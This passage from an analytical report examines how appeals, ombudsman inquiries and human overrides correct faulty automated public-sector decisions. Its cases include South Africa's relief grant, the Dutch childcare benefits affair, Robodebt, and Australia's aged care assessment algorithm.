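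An appeal can only correct what the judges recognise as an error. For a parent who had proved most of her costs, *h* in the formula was close to zero before October 2019, however many parents appealed. A low reversal rate in those years would have looked like evidence of careful decisions. The precedents also bound the district judges who might otherwise have corrected some of the results. A new precedent does not normally reopen old cases, so the government needed special legislation to compensate tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had long been unable to appeal.

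### South Africa's relief grant

In South Africa, the automated check itself is still in dispute. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for adults who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to roughly eight million people.

People apply online, and the grant agency, SASSA, automatically checks their details against government records, including those on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also asks the banks how much money came into the applicant's account that month. If the total is above R624, SASSA refuses the grant. If the bank and the government records disagree, SASSA uses the bank's figure.

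A deposit may be a loan or money for someone else rather than income, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Suppose a woman's sister pays R700 into the woman's account to keep it safe. The system counts all of it as income, which puts the woman over the limit for the grant.

She could appeal online to an independent tribunal within 90 days. But the rules barred her from submitting any evidence or information that she had not given SASSA when she applied, such as a letter from her sister, and the application form did not let her add anything it did not ask for.

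Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, took the government to court in 2023. They cited a 2021 study that estimated the system had wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, largely because the unemployment data was more than a year old. The finance ministry replied that a grant this large needs protection against fraud and that no other method could prove individual incomes as reliably as bank checks. It said that people whom the checks wrongly excluded could appeal. But the government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow because it allowed no further evidence.

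The High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government on 23 January 2025 in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The judge accepted that public money needs safeguards but found the ones in this case unreasonable and unfair. Both sides agreed that the government databases were unreliable, and the judge called it absurd to expect applicants to keep them up to date. SASSA had described the bank check as a blunt instrument in its own reports. The judge concluded that the government kept using it to reduce the number of recipients and save money.

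The court declared the database checks, the bank checks, the online-only application and the ban on new evidence invalid. It also defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments, so the sister's R700 would no longer count.

The ruling has not yet helped people in her position. The government appealed, and in South Africa an appeal usually suspends the order. The campaigners wanted the appeal to cover only certain parts of the order, but the Gauteng High Court allowed an appeal against all of it to avoid further delay. As a result, even the part of the order dealing with the ban on new evidence did not take effect, although the government had found that ban hard to defend.

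The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the government argued that rejected applicants learn why they were rejected and can correct the relevant database. The tribunal then checks the databases again. This works if the woman's name is still on a student aid list from years ago and she can persuade the student aid office to remove it. It doesn't help with the deposit, because the bank's record of it is accurate.

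The campaigners' lawyer told the court that people lodge a million appeals a month, that the tribunal refuses 99 per cent of them, and that the databases may wrongly exclude as many as 33 per cent of applicants. The two percentages may not cover the same people, and many people who do not qualify probably appeal because it is easy to do online. But if even a third of the appealed decisions were wrong, the tribunal would be correcting only about three in every hundred of those errors.

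The government has a serious practical argument. Its lawyer said that staff could never replace an online system that reaches 15 million people a month, and that payments would stop while the government redesigned it. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the government estimated that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered would cost up to R139 billion a year. Most of that would come from paying more people a larger grant, which has little to do with the appeal procedure. Letting an applicant send a letter from her sister would be much cheaper, although it would require staff to read the letters.

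The judges reserved their decision. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that it was still outstanding on 25 November. The government has put its plans for a permanent replacement on hold until the court rules.

### One case or the whole system?

If an agency has recorded one man's income wrongly, an appeal can fully resolve the problem by correcting both the decision and the record. If it corrects only the decision, a system that checks the same database every month may refuse him again.

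If the rule is wrong, an appeal corrects only the appellant's own case unless someone with power over the rule learns of the result and acts on it. That did not happen in 431 first-level Robodebt appeals. The reforms that followed were meant to prevent a repetition. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy. Its president must inform ministers and agencies of systemic problems. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend a hearing, and it can refer an important case to a senior panel whose rulings other members normally have to take into account.

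Kyrou was confident that these and other changes would together prevent another Robodebt, and thought that with them the tribunal would have acted by March 2017. That may be right, but Kyrou also conceded in the speech that the department could have avoided a ruling from the senior panel by offering to settle. An agency that knows which cases it will lose can still settle with the few people who get that far. The duty to report systemic problems is harder to avoid by settling, because it depends on a pattern across many cases.

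Agencies could also look for such patterns themselves. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* urges all Australian agencies whose decisions go to the tribunal to learn from its rulings. Finding other wrong decisions is easier when a rule-based system made them, because the agency can usually search its records for everyone a faulty rule affected. In Robodebt, once the department knew that averaging had produced one false debt, it could have listed the others based on the same calculation. The search is harder with a machine-learned model, because one wrong score may not show which others are wrong.

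A search of this kind can identify people who never appealed. In the example of 100,000 refusals, if one faulty rule caused all 5,000 errors, a single successful appeal could be enough to correct them all.

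## What can an ombudsman do that an appeal cannot?

An appeal normally deals with a single decision, but an ombudsman who receives one complaint can investigate how the agency treated everyone else, including people who never objected. The ombudsman can also examine failures that no tribunal would hear about, such as a department neglecting its own software. But in most countries an ombudsman can only recommend a remedy, and the agency decides how to respond.

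### From complaint to recommendation

Anyone who thinks a public body has treated them badly can normally complain to an ombudsman, but usually must first give the body a chance to put things right. The European Ombudsman, who deals with EU institutions, cannot open an inquiry for people who have skipped that step. According to the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the office handled 3,490 new complaints in 2025, 54 per cent more than the year before, partly because AI tools had told people about it. The tools often gave bad advice. Inadmissible complaints rose by 86 per cent, while inquiries rose by only 19 per cent, to 492.

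Many ombudsmen stay out of disputes that a tribunal could settle. Dutch law generally bars the National Ombudsman from investigating a decision that the person can still appeal, unless the decision is late.

Once an inquiry begins, the ombudsman's staff can usually demand files and question officials, whereas a tribunal depends more on what the two sides choose to submit. Most ombudsmen can also open investigations on their own initiative, which Australians call "own motion" investigations.

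The ombudsman then judges whether there was maladministration, which is broader than unlawfulness and includes delay, poor explanations and needless harshness. The Dutch Nationale ombudsman (2026) lists four tests: good contact with citizens, doing what is necessary, working for all citizens and acting honestly. An ombudsman can therefore criticise an agency for something the courts allow. This mattered in the childcare benefits affair, where the highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment demands until 2019.

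If the agency is at fault, the ombudsman recommends a remedy, publishes the findings and later asks what the agency has done. EU institutions accepted 89 per cent of the solutions the European Ombudsman proposed in cases closed in 2024 and 78 per cent of its suggestions for improvement, but only 72 per cent of all its proposals. If these figures cover the same cases, the institutions must have accepted well under 72 per cent of formal recommendations, the only other kind of proposal. That is plausible, since the ombudsman tends to make formal recommendations when the two sides already disagree.

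### One fault behind many complaints

In 2024 and 2025 the Dutch National Ombudsman received many complaints about Waternet, which collects taxes for the water authority around Amsterdam. Waternet had sent no tax bills for years because of problems with a new IT system. When it fixed the problems, residents received several bills at once, the ombudsman reports. Someone who appealed against one of those bills would have had to argue about the amount, which may well have been correct, and only the complaints together showed what had gone wrong.

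Suppose a faulty rule affects 5,000 people and one in 200 of them complains. The ombudsman receives about 25 similar complaints and has good reason to ask the agency about its software. If the fault affects only 20 people, the ombudsman will probably hear nothing. When each of *n* people complains with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one complaint is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

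If a fault affects 20 people and each has a 0.005 probability of complaining, the chance of at least one complaint is a little under 10 per cent. Counting complaints therefore works well for finding common faults but poorly for finding unusual cases that nobody foresaw. A single complaint can make up for small numbers, though, if the complainant knows of others in the same position.

### The Dutch inquiry of 2017

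In February 2016 a lawyer complained to the National Ombudsman that the benefits office of the Dutch tax administration was taking too long over seven objections she had filed for three clients. She also said that the office had stopped childcare benefit for all 232 families who used the same childminding agency. The ombudsman decided to investigate how the office had treated the whole group.

The investigation report *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"; van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017) reconstructs how inspectors looking for fraud visited 20 childminders and checked the agency's books. They found gaps in the records but reached no conclusion about individual families. In July 2014 the benefits office nevertheless entered an end date of 1 September in its system for all the families. It told the parents that their benefit would stop, and asked for their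 evidence six days later.

The office did not say in its decisions which documents were missing, so parents could hardly tell what to argue. They lodged 390 objections, and the office missed the legal deadline in 41 per cent of them, by an average of 18 months.

Most parents could not pay for childcare once the office stopped the benefit. The office then used the unpaid months from September as a reason to also reclaim the money for January to August. The highest administrative court rejected this reasoning in March 2017.

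In August 2017 the ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, concluded that the office had acted disproportionately and could have achieved the same aim by less drastic means. He pointed out that an earlier inquiry had reached much the same conclusion after the office made 3,745 families wait three to six months for a different child benefit. The report recommended that the office follow the proper legal procedure, tell people which documents were missing and re-examine rejected objections in light of the court's ruling. It also recommended an apology and some compensation for the parents.

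The tax administration (Belastingdienst, 2017) replied within the three-month deadline, admitting that it had paid too little attention to citizens and accepting most of the recommendations. It had already changed its procedure in July 2016, five months after the lawyer's complaint, so that it no longer ended a benefit while it was still investigating. It conceded much less on compensation, offering more flexible payment deadlines and instalment plans and telling parents that they could claim damages under the ordinary rules. In September, the Ministerie van Financiën (2017) had prepared a note for the state secretary on the legal consequences of apologising.

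By February 2018 the Belastingdienst (2018) had re-examined 55 closed files, changed the result in five, and refused all three claims for damages. Of the 166 parents who had objected to losing their benefit for 2014, 108 had won back at least part of it through an objection or appeal. By then, parents who had challenged their own decisions had gained far more than the rest had gained from the ombudsman's recommendation.

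The ombudsman wrote again in April 2018 to ask about apologies and the number of objections, and the Belastingdienst (2018) answered in May. But the government treated the case as isolated and its problems as already solved, according to *Ongekend onrecht*, the report of the parliamentary inquiry into the affair (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020). The tax publisher Nextens reported that in 2019, after another court ruling about one of the families, Van Zutphen again asked the state secretary to find a solution for all of them.

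In late 2019, the government decided to compensate the group, more than two years after the ombudsman's report and five years after the benefits stopped. According to Nextens, a parent who had wrongly lost €10,000 would receive an extra €2,500 for financial loss and €500 for each half-year until the office corrected the mistake.

### What officials told the ombudsman about Robodebt

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates Australian federal agencies, began looking into Robodebt in early 2017 after a surge of complaints and published a report that April. The report criticised the department for sending unclear letters and giving poor help to people who had to explain old income. The department accepted the report's recommendations to improve both.

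But in the report, the ombudsman did not question whether the department could lawfully treat average income as actual income. The ombudsman was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. That finding did not help people whose debts existed only because the department did not know when they had earned the money. The government then cited the report to defend the scheme, which kept using averages for another two and a half years.

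An in-house government lawyer warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. The royal commission found in 2023 that officials in the two departments responsible had misled the ombudsman's office about the scheme's legal basis. It recommended that agencies have a statutory duty to help the ombudsman with such investigations.

The department complied with the recommendations fairly quickly, but the main injustice continued. An ombudsman who accepts an agency's account of the law can leave people worse off than if there had been no inquiry, because the agency can then cite independent approval.

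### When the law changed and the software did not

Eight years later the same office investigated the continued automatic cancellation of job seekers' payments after a change in the law. Before April 2022, an official who found that someone had persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse had to reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so the official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for example when a person had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

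According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), officials still decided only whether a person had a reasonable excuse. As soon as they recorded that the person had none, the software cancelled the payment. Although an official took part in every case, nobody considered the question that Parliament had added.

The cancellations affected 964 people, who each lost at least four weeks of income. Someone who appealed would probably have argued about their excuse, unaware that the official should have asked a further question.

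The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations stopped these cancellations in July 2024 and told the ombudsman of them about five months later. The ombudsman opened an investigation and published the results in August 2025.

The investigators traced the mistake to the drafting of the law. The department's policy staff had assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers had assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021 Services Australia, which makes the payments, asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, the department wrote that the bill was intended to support existing processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

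Both agencies had quality checks, but these mainly covered the decisions officials made. The Commonwealth Ombudsman received no assurance that anyone had tested whether the software followed the law. A tribunal deciding whether one person had a good reason to miss an appointment would have had little cause to read four-year-old emails about the drafting of a bill.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted all the recommendations on the day the ombudsman published them (*Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*, 2025). Four months later the ombudsman checked how the department was treating the people affected. By 1 December 2025, 604 of the 964 people affected had received a total of about A$873,000, an average of about A$1,445 each, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

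The ombudsman nevertheless found the repayment process neither fair nor reasonable. The department paid only people it believed would have kept their benefit if an official had considered their case properly. Anyone who disagreed, or had suffered other losses, had to find evidence about events up to three years earlier. The letters confirming compensation did not state the amount. The investigators also found that First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected but 16 per cent of users of the employment service, a disparity that one person's appeal would not have revealed.

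The department accepted these recommendations as well. Since October 2026, it has used its own records to find people likely to qualify for compensation and invite them to claim, for non-financial harm as well as lost money, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. This answers part of the criticism, although people still have to apply.

The department has taken longer to act on another recommendation. The 2022 law required the head of the department to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules to ensure that digital employment services treat people fairly. In August 2025 the ombudsman recommended that the department finally do so. The department consulted on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October, more than four years after Parliament imposed the duty.

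The recommendation not to resume the cancellations until they were lawful has had more effect so far. Duggan (2026), the head of the department, writes in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for persistent failures will remain paused until the necessary safeguards are in place, probably in early 2027. The government has promised human involvement in key parts of the process. On 26 October 2026 the department resumed a different type of cancellation, for people who do not re-engage with the service within four weeks of being told to. The ombudsman had also noted concerns about that type.

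### Automation without a law

Finland's tax administration was using software to decide large numbers of tax cases without any official taking part. In November 2019 Maija Sakslin, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman, ruled on complaints about this practice and held that it lacked a proper legal basis. The Finnish constitution requires the use of public power to be based on an act of parliament. It also makes officials answerable for their actions, and it was unclear who answered for a decision that software had made.

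A taxpayer could have appealed to correct the amount of tax, but would have had little reason to ask whether the tax administration had authority to use the software. Sakslin did not have to find any particular assessment wrong to address that question.

The tax administration kept its automated system running while the government drafted general legislation, which came into force in May 2023, three and a half years after the decision. Parliament's constitutional law committee had raised similar objections to automated decisions, so the ombudsman's office was not the only source of pressure. But the result went well beyond what a successful tax appeal could normally achieve.

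France's Defender of Rights, who acts as both ombudsman and equality body, addressed a related gap in a November 2024 report on algorithms in public services. French law has special safeguards for fully automated decisions, but an authority can avoid them by having an official take part, and the Defender warned that this participation is sometimes nominal. She recommended clearer legal criteria for human intervention and a stronger right to an explanation, including for partly automated decisions. The recommendations were for lawmakers and public bodies in general, so no single agency had to accept or refuse them, and it is hard to say who has complied.

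### Inquiries that start before the complaints

People cannot complain about a system they have never heard of, so the ombudsman of New South Wales asked public bodies in the Australian state what they were using. Sinclair reports in *Report on Automated Decision Tools Calls for Curbs and Collaboration* that the ombudsman identified 275 automated decision tools, and that the findings led to new calls for mandatory reporting. Of these tools, 198 were in state government and 77 in local councils, according to Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines*.

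A survey like this gives the ombudsman and the public a list of tools they could investigate. It does not establish that any of the tools is faulty, and it imposes no requirements on agencies. It also depends on officials recognising their own software as automated decision-making and reporting it, which is the main argument for making such reports compulsory.

The European Ombudsman tried to influence AI systems before they were introduced. In March 2024 the office asked the European Commission about three tools it was developing or planning to buy. One would summarise public comments on proposed laws, another would search documents in competition cases, and the third would help staff research and draft replies to people who complain that a member state has broken EU law. The Commission answered in July and met the ombudsman's staff in September. It stressed that its employees would stay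 in control of the replies.

Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, doubted in her *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative on how the European Commission decides* that this would be enough. The Commission cannot expect staff to repeat all of the software's reasoning, because that would cancel out the time it saves. Allowing them to depart from its suggestions may not help much either. O'Reilly wanted the Commission to train staff to check the output critically and to make clear in its procedures that it encourages them to depart from the software when a case calls for it.

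O'Reilly also reminded the Commission that the AI Act's strictest requirements cover only some of the Commission's AI systems, while the principles of good administration apply to all of them. The Commission must be able to give reasons for a decision even when the software it used is not classed as high-risk.

The initiative ended in December 2024, after nine months. The ombudsman made observations but no finding of maladministration, so the Commission had no formal recommendation to accept or reject. The ombudsman stepped in before any of the three tools was in use, when changing the working procedures costs much less than compensating people later.

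### Are recommendations too late and too easy to ignore?

Dutch experience gives critics a good deal of support. Nearly five years after the report on the 232 families, the Nationale ombudsman (2022) was monitoring compensation for victims of the wider affair and devoted a chapter to earlier recommendations that the authorities had not yet followed. In June 2025, the Nationale ombudsman (2025) and two fellow ombudsmen told parliament that the government had ignored signals, advice and rights. A member of parliament made a similar complaint in the debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*, citing the National Ombudsman's reports among the warnings that had been set aside.

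The dates also make it hard to judge how much an ombudsman achieved. The Dutch benefits office changed its procedure a year before the report came out. The inquiry may have encouraged the change, but the office was also facing hundreds of objections. In Australia, the department stopped the unlawful cancellations before it told the ombudsman about them, so the ombudsman can take no credit for stopping them. The later improvements to the compensation process are more likely to be the ombudsman's work, because they follow specific criticisms in the second report.

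Ombudsmen could be given the power to issue binding orders. An agency could then no longer accept a recommendation to compensate people but offer them an instalment plan instead. But agencies would probably defend themselves as they do in court, with lawyers and formal appeals, and might volunteer less information. Many useful recommendations would also be difficult to turn into orders. For example, an ombudsman could hardly order a parliament to pass a law on automated decisions like the one Finland eventually passed.

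The power to make binding decisions would not have solved the problem in Robodebt, since the tribunal already had it. The ombudsman could look beyond individual cases and report publicly, which the tribunal could not, but it lacked a correct account of the law. If the ombudsman had seen the tribunal's private rulings against income averaging and published their reasoning in April 2017, the department would have found it much harder to treat each loss as an isolated case.

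## What happens when assessors may not change the result?

In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on another Australian system, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which sets how much government-funded care an older person gets at home. A trained assessor interviews every applicant. But since 1 November 2025, when the Support at Home programme began, neither the assessor nor the official who signs the decision has been allowed to change the funding level the software produces.

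### From interview to notice

The health department pays outside organisations to carry out the assessments, under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's summary *Aged care single assessment system*. An assessor visits or phones the applicant, asks about health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers in the IAT. The assessor can also use any of 11 clinically validated tests built into the tool.

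A first algorithm then works out the funding level in three steps, according to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The steps cover, in order, what the person can do, how well their present help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than others with similar scores. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two steps. The third uses regression equations, which are weights calculated from data on earlier assessments, and the rules do not include them.

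The result is one of Support at Home's eight levels, a place in a more basic programme, or no ongoing help. At launch the levels paid from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. A second algorithm sets the applicant's priority, which determines how long they wait for the money. At the end of June 2026 the wait was under a month for urgent cases, five to six months for medium priority and seven to eight months for standard priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies*.

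An official called an assessment delegate then makes the formal decision, and the applicant receives a notice. The delegate has to adopt the algorithm's level, so the software effectively sets it alone, although the process is formally decision support. European data protection law does not apply here, but a delegate with no authority to change the level would fail its test for meaningful human involvement.

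### How the override disappeared

Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early guidance from the department had promised assessors an override. On 31 October 2025, the day before the new programme began, the department published a revised manual that restricted the override. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. They could no longer override it to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home care, a change worth about A$7,700 a year to that person at launch.

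The override function stayed in the software for the permitted purposes. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts.

The department's main reason was legal. It told the organisations that section 81-10 of the rules prescribes the criteria for each level and does not allow assessors to choose a different level. Paul Scarr, an opposition senator, told parliament in *Senate Speech* (Scarr, 2026) that the section did not mention overrides. Both can be right, since a rule that fixes the criteria completely need not forbid exceptions. The Ombudsman later agreed that the law gives assessors no power to replace the result. This explains why officials could not allow overrides, but the government wrote the rules, so whether officials should be able to allow them remains an open question.

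The department also argued that the algorithm gives people with similar needs the same funding, and that funds are limited. The argument has some merit. Two good assessors can disagree about the same person, and if one is generous, someone else may wait longer. But the algorithm can also consistently assign the wrong funding level to people with the same answers. An expert commentary in Aged Care Insite points out that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate, and that the errors compound when the tool combines the results. According to the commentary, there are no known studies of how well such combined assessments predict the services people go on to need.

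Liao reports evidence from a Senate hearing that the department never trialled the algorithm before its introduction. The 2023 trial of 22,002 assessments that the department often cites was meant to collect data for building the classification system. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm that reviewed the data, called it prudent to run such a system for a period before it affects anyone's funding. The firm considered it important that a person might still make the final funding decision. Its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove that person.

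A trial of that size also contains little information about rare conditions. If one applicant in a thousand has a particular disease, the data would include about 22 people with it.

### Motor neurone disease

Motor neurone disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, often within a few years. Someone who can walk and dress without help may need help with both six months later. An assessment that records what people can do on the day may therefore show that this person is coping fairly well, and if they are given standard priority, they could lose the ability to walk before their wait ends.

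In April 2026, after the Ombudsman had opened an investigation, the patients' organisation MND Australia asked for it to cover the algorithm itself as well as the complaints about it (*Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm*, 2026). On 3 June the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. By then, Liao writes, the tool had repeatedly failed to identify rapidly deteriorating cases as urgent. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said in March that the tool was "doing a good job", but later acknowledged that he was "not satisfied" with how it set priorities and ordered a review.

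The pathway probably helps the people it covers a great deal, but it does nothing for someone with a less well-known illness that progresses just as fast and has no organisation to lobby for its patients. The government must recognise a group before it creates a pathway for them, and an unusual case may be the only one of its kind.

Age and frailty can cause similar problems. HelloCare describes people in their nineties to whom the tool assigned waits of up to a year, and a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait. Others were assigned less support than they were already receiving, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, said it had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate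 human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These examples are good evidence that such cases exist, but they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because providers earn more when their clients have more funding and people send in examples because something went wrong.

### Correcting an answer and changing the result

If an assessor mistakenly enters "rarely falls" for a woman who falls twice a week, the assessor can correct the answer once someone notices. The algorithm then runs again, and she may get a higher level. At launch, the rules gave delegates 42 days after a decision to request a correction. By July 2026, delegates could also return a completed assessment to the assessor if they found errors.

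A man with a fast-progressing disease may still be able to wash, dress and walk. The algorithm gives him a low level because it doesn't account for how his condition will worsen in the coming months. His answers are all accurate, so the assessor has nothing to correct. An assessor allowed to change the result could give him a higher level and record the reason. Otherwise, the assessor can help him only by entering false information.

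A wrong result can come from a wrong answer, a formula that gives a true answer too little weight, or a fact the tool doesn't cover. Correcting the input fixes only the first of these problems.

This underlies a dispute between the department and its critics. The department attributed wrong results to assessors' entries, and the independent MP Monique Ryan replied that it had "missed the point", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Careless entries no doubt cause some wrong results, but blaming the entries makes sense only if accurate ones always lead to an appropriate level, which the critics deny.

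The ban on overrides may also damage the department's data. The department has promised to monitor the algorithm's results and refine it. If assessors could override a result and give written reasons, the department could learn where they thought the tool had failed. If an assessor exaggerates an answer instead, the record shows a sicker person who received a suitable level, and the algorithm appears to have worked. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens.

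### What assessors describe

Scarr read out the words of an assessor who felt "fury and frustration" at what the assessment had become. The assessor called the scoring algorithm "ridiculously simplistic" and said that the ban on overrides was the worst thing the government had done. This is one person's testimony, chosen by an opponent of the policy, but the complaint is specific. She objected to the scoring and to her own lack of power, rather than to having to use a questionnaire.

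Weisenberger (2026) writes in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable* that about one in four people assessed never meet their assessor because the assessment takes place by phone. An assessor on the phone can't watch the applicant get out of a chair or see the state of the kitchen. They have to rely more on what applicants say about themselves, and many applicants understate their difficulties. Assessors who doubted the answers could once override the result, but now their doubts affect it only if they record a different answer.

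Assessment services were also under strain when the rules changed. According to ANAO, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing prepared talking points for phone calls to the assessment organisations on the eve of the launch, which acknowledged that assessors were "under a lot of pressure" to understand the reforms while keeping assessments moving. The department used the same calls to tell the organisations about the new limits on overrides. The briefing for managers was to follow in the week after the limits took effect.

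### What the review figures show

An applicant who disagrees with the funding level has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department in writing for an internal review. Liao reports that 989 people did so between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year. The monthly rate rose tenfold, from about 14 requests to about 141.

The department had finalised 606 of the requests by early June.

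| Outcome | Requests | Share of 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

The four published outcomes add up to 541, which leaves 65 requests unexplained. If the department considered and affirmed all 65, it changed 46 per cent of the decisions it reviewed on their merits. If it changed all 65, the figure is 68 per cent.

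Most applicants did not reach that stage. The figures don't include reasons for withdrawal or lack of standing. The withdrawn requests could include those of people who received a new assessment, gave up, moved into residential care or died. Only the applicant or a registered supporter may ask for a review, so some of the 102 requests without standing may have come from a son or daughter who had never registered.

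They also do not show why the department changed 132 decisions. The rules presumably bind its reviewers as they bind delegates, so many successful applicants may have won because someone had entered a wrong answer. An applicant whose answers were all correct could then lose the review for the same reason he was first given a low level.

Like other reversal rates, these figures don't measure how often the tool is wrong. Requests may have risen because the tool makes more mistakes, because people learned from the news coverage that they could object, or because assessors can no longer settle a disagreement before the notice goes out. Requests are also rare. The department has cited more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if it kept up that pace, fewer than one applicant in a hundred asked for a review.

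### The Ombudsman's report

After an investigation, the Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors had no authority to change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how the system turned answers into results.

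The report also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One called for a clear way to seek review, explanations in plain language and publication of the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions. Critics had been comparing home care assessment to Robodebt for months. According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the comparison is inexact because an assessor still interviews each applicant for home care. The interview is an improvement, but the assessor's conclusions affect the result only to the extent that the questionnaire can record them.

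The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box model and that independent experts could examine it. The official meant that the equations can be read, which is true of a regression but often not of a neural network. That makes no practical difference to an applicant who can't see them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could reproduce a result from it.

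The main recommendation was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this without committing to it, and pointed to a narrower procedure for escalating complex cases. It defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and the 200,000 later assessments, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

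The investigators did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how many people had received wrong results. MND Australia had wanted the inquiry to examine the algorithm itself, which has still not been done. The finding about overrides doesn't depend on that examination, because any tool will get some cases wrong, and assessors who noticed an error had no power to change the result.

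### Override or escalation?

On 2 July 2026, before the Ombudsman reported, the Senate passed a bill by Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, with only the governing Labor party voting against it. The bill would let qualified assessors override a result that understated someone's needs or priority, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives and by August had shut down debate on the bill there.

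The government objected that a broad discretion would make funding less fair and slow access. Rae said the bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and add around five months to the wait. Egan (2026) called these figures unsubstantiated in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. A$6 billion would pay for about 780,000 one-year moves from level 3 to level 4. To reach that cost, assessors would have to raise a very large number of results, or raise some of them by a lot. Yet Rae also said that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". Both statements can be true only if assessors would often grant more than people need.

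That is possible, because the bill allows only upward corrections and an assessor who has just visited someone at home has reason to be generous with public money. But the government could deal with this risk by requiring written reasons and checking a sample of overrides, since it already planned to monitor those it permitted. It could also publish how often assessors overrode the tool before November 2025, if it has the figures. They would be a better guide to the cost than either side's guesses.

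On the morning of the Senate vote, Rae announced an alternative. Delegates would be able to escalate difficult cases to the System Governor, the head of the department, who would have discretion to change the result. The government now expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

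A Senate committee has since sided with the Ombudsman, though it can't compel the government to act. Its interim report in late November recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee wants the law changed immediately, and cautions that an override would not fix the faults in the scoring.

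The value of the January route will depend largely on who can start it. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which supports older people in disputes about their care, wants applicants and their advocates to be able to escalate a decision. Under the plan Rae described in July, the delegate does this. If a man's answers were all correct but his file left something out, a delegate who may never have spoken to him would have to notice the gap from the file.

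## Do reviewers notice when the system is wrong about an unusual case?

Some of the Australian aged care assessors could see that the tool was wrong about someone, but they had no power to change the result. Most systems with human review give the reviewer that power, but it helps a person with an unusual case only if the reviewer notices the problem, overrides the system and makes a better decision.

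Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. If a woman leaves the address field blank because her address is protected, an official can ask her why it is empty, whereas software treats her like everyone else who left it blank.

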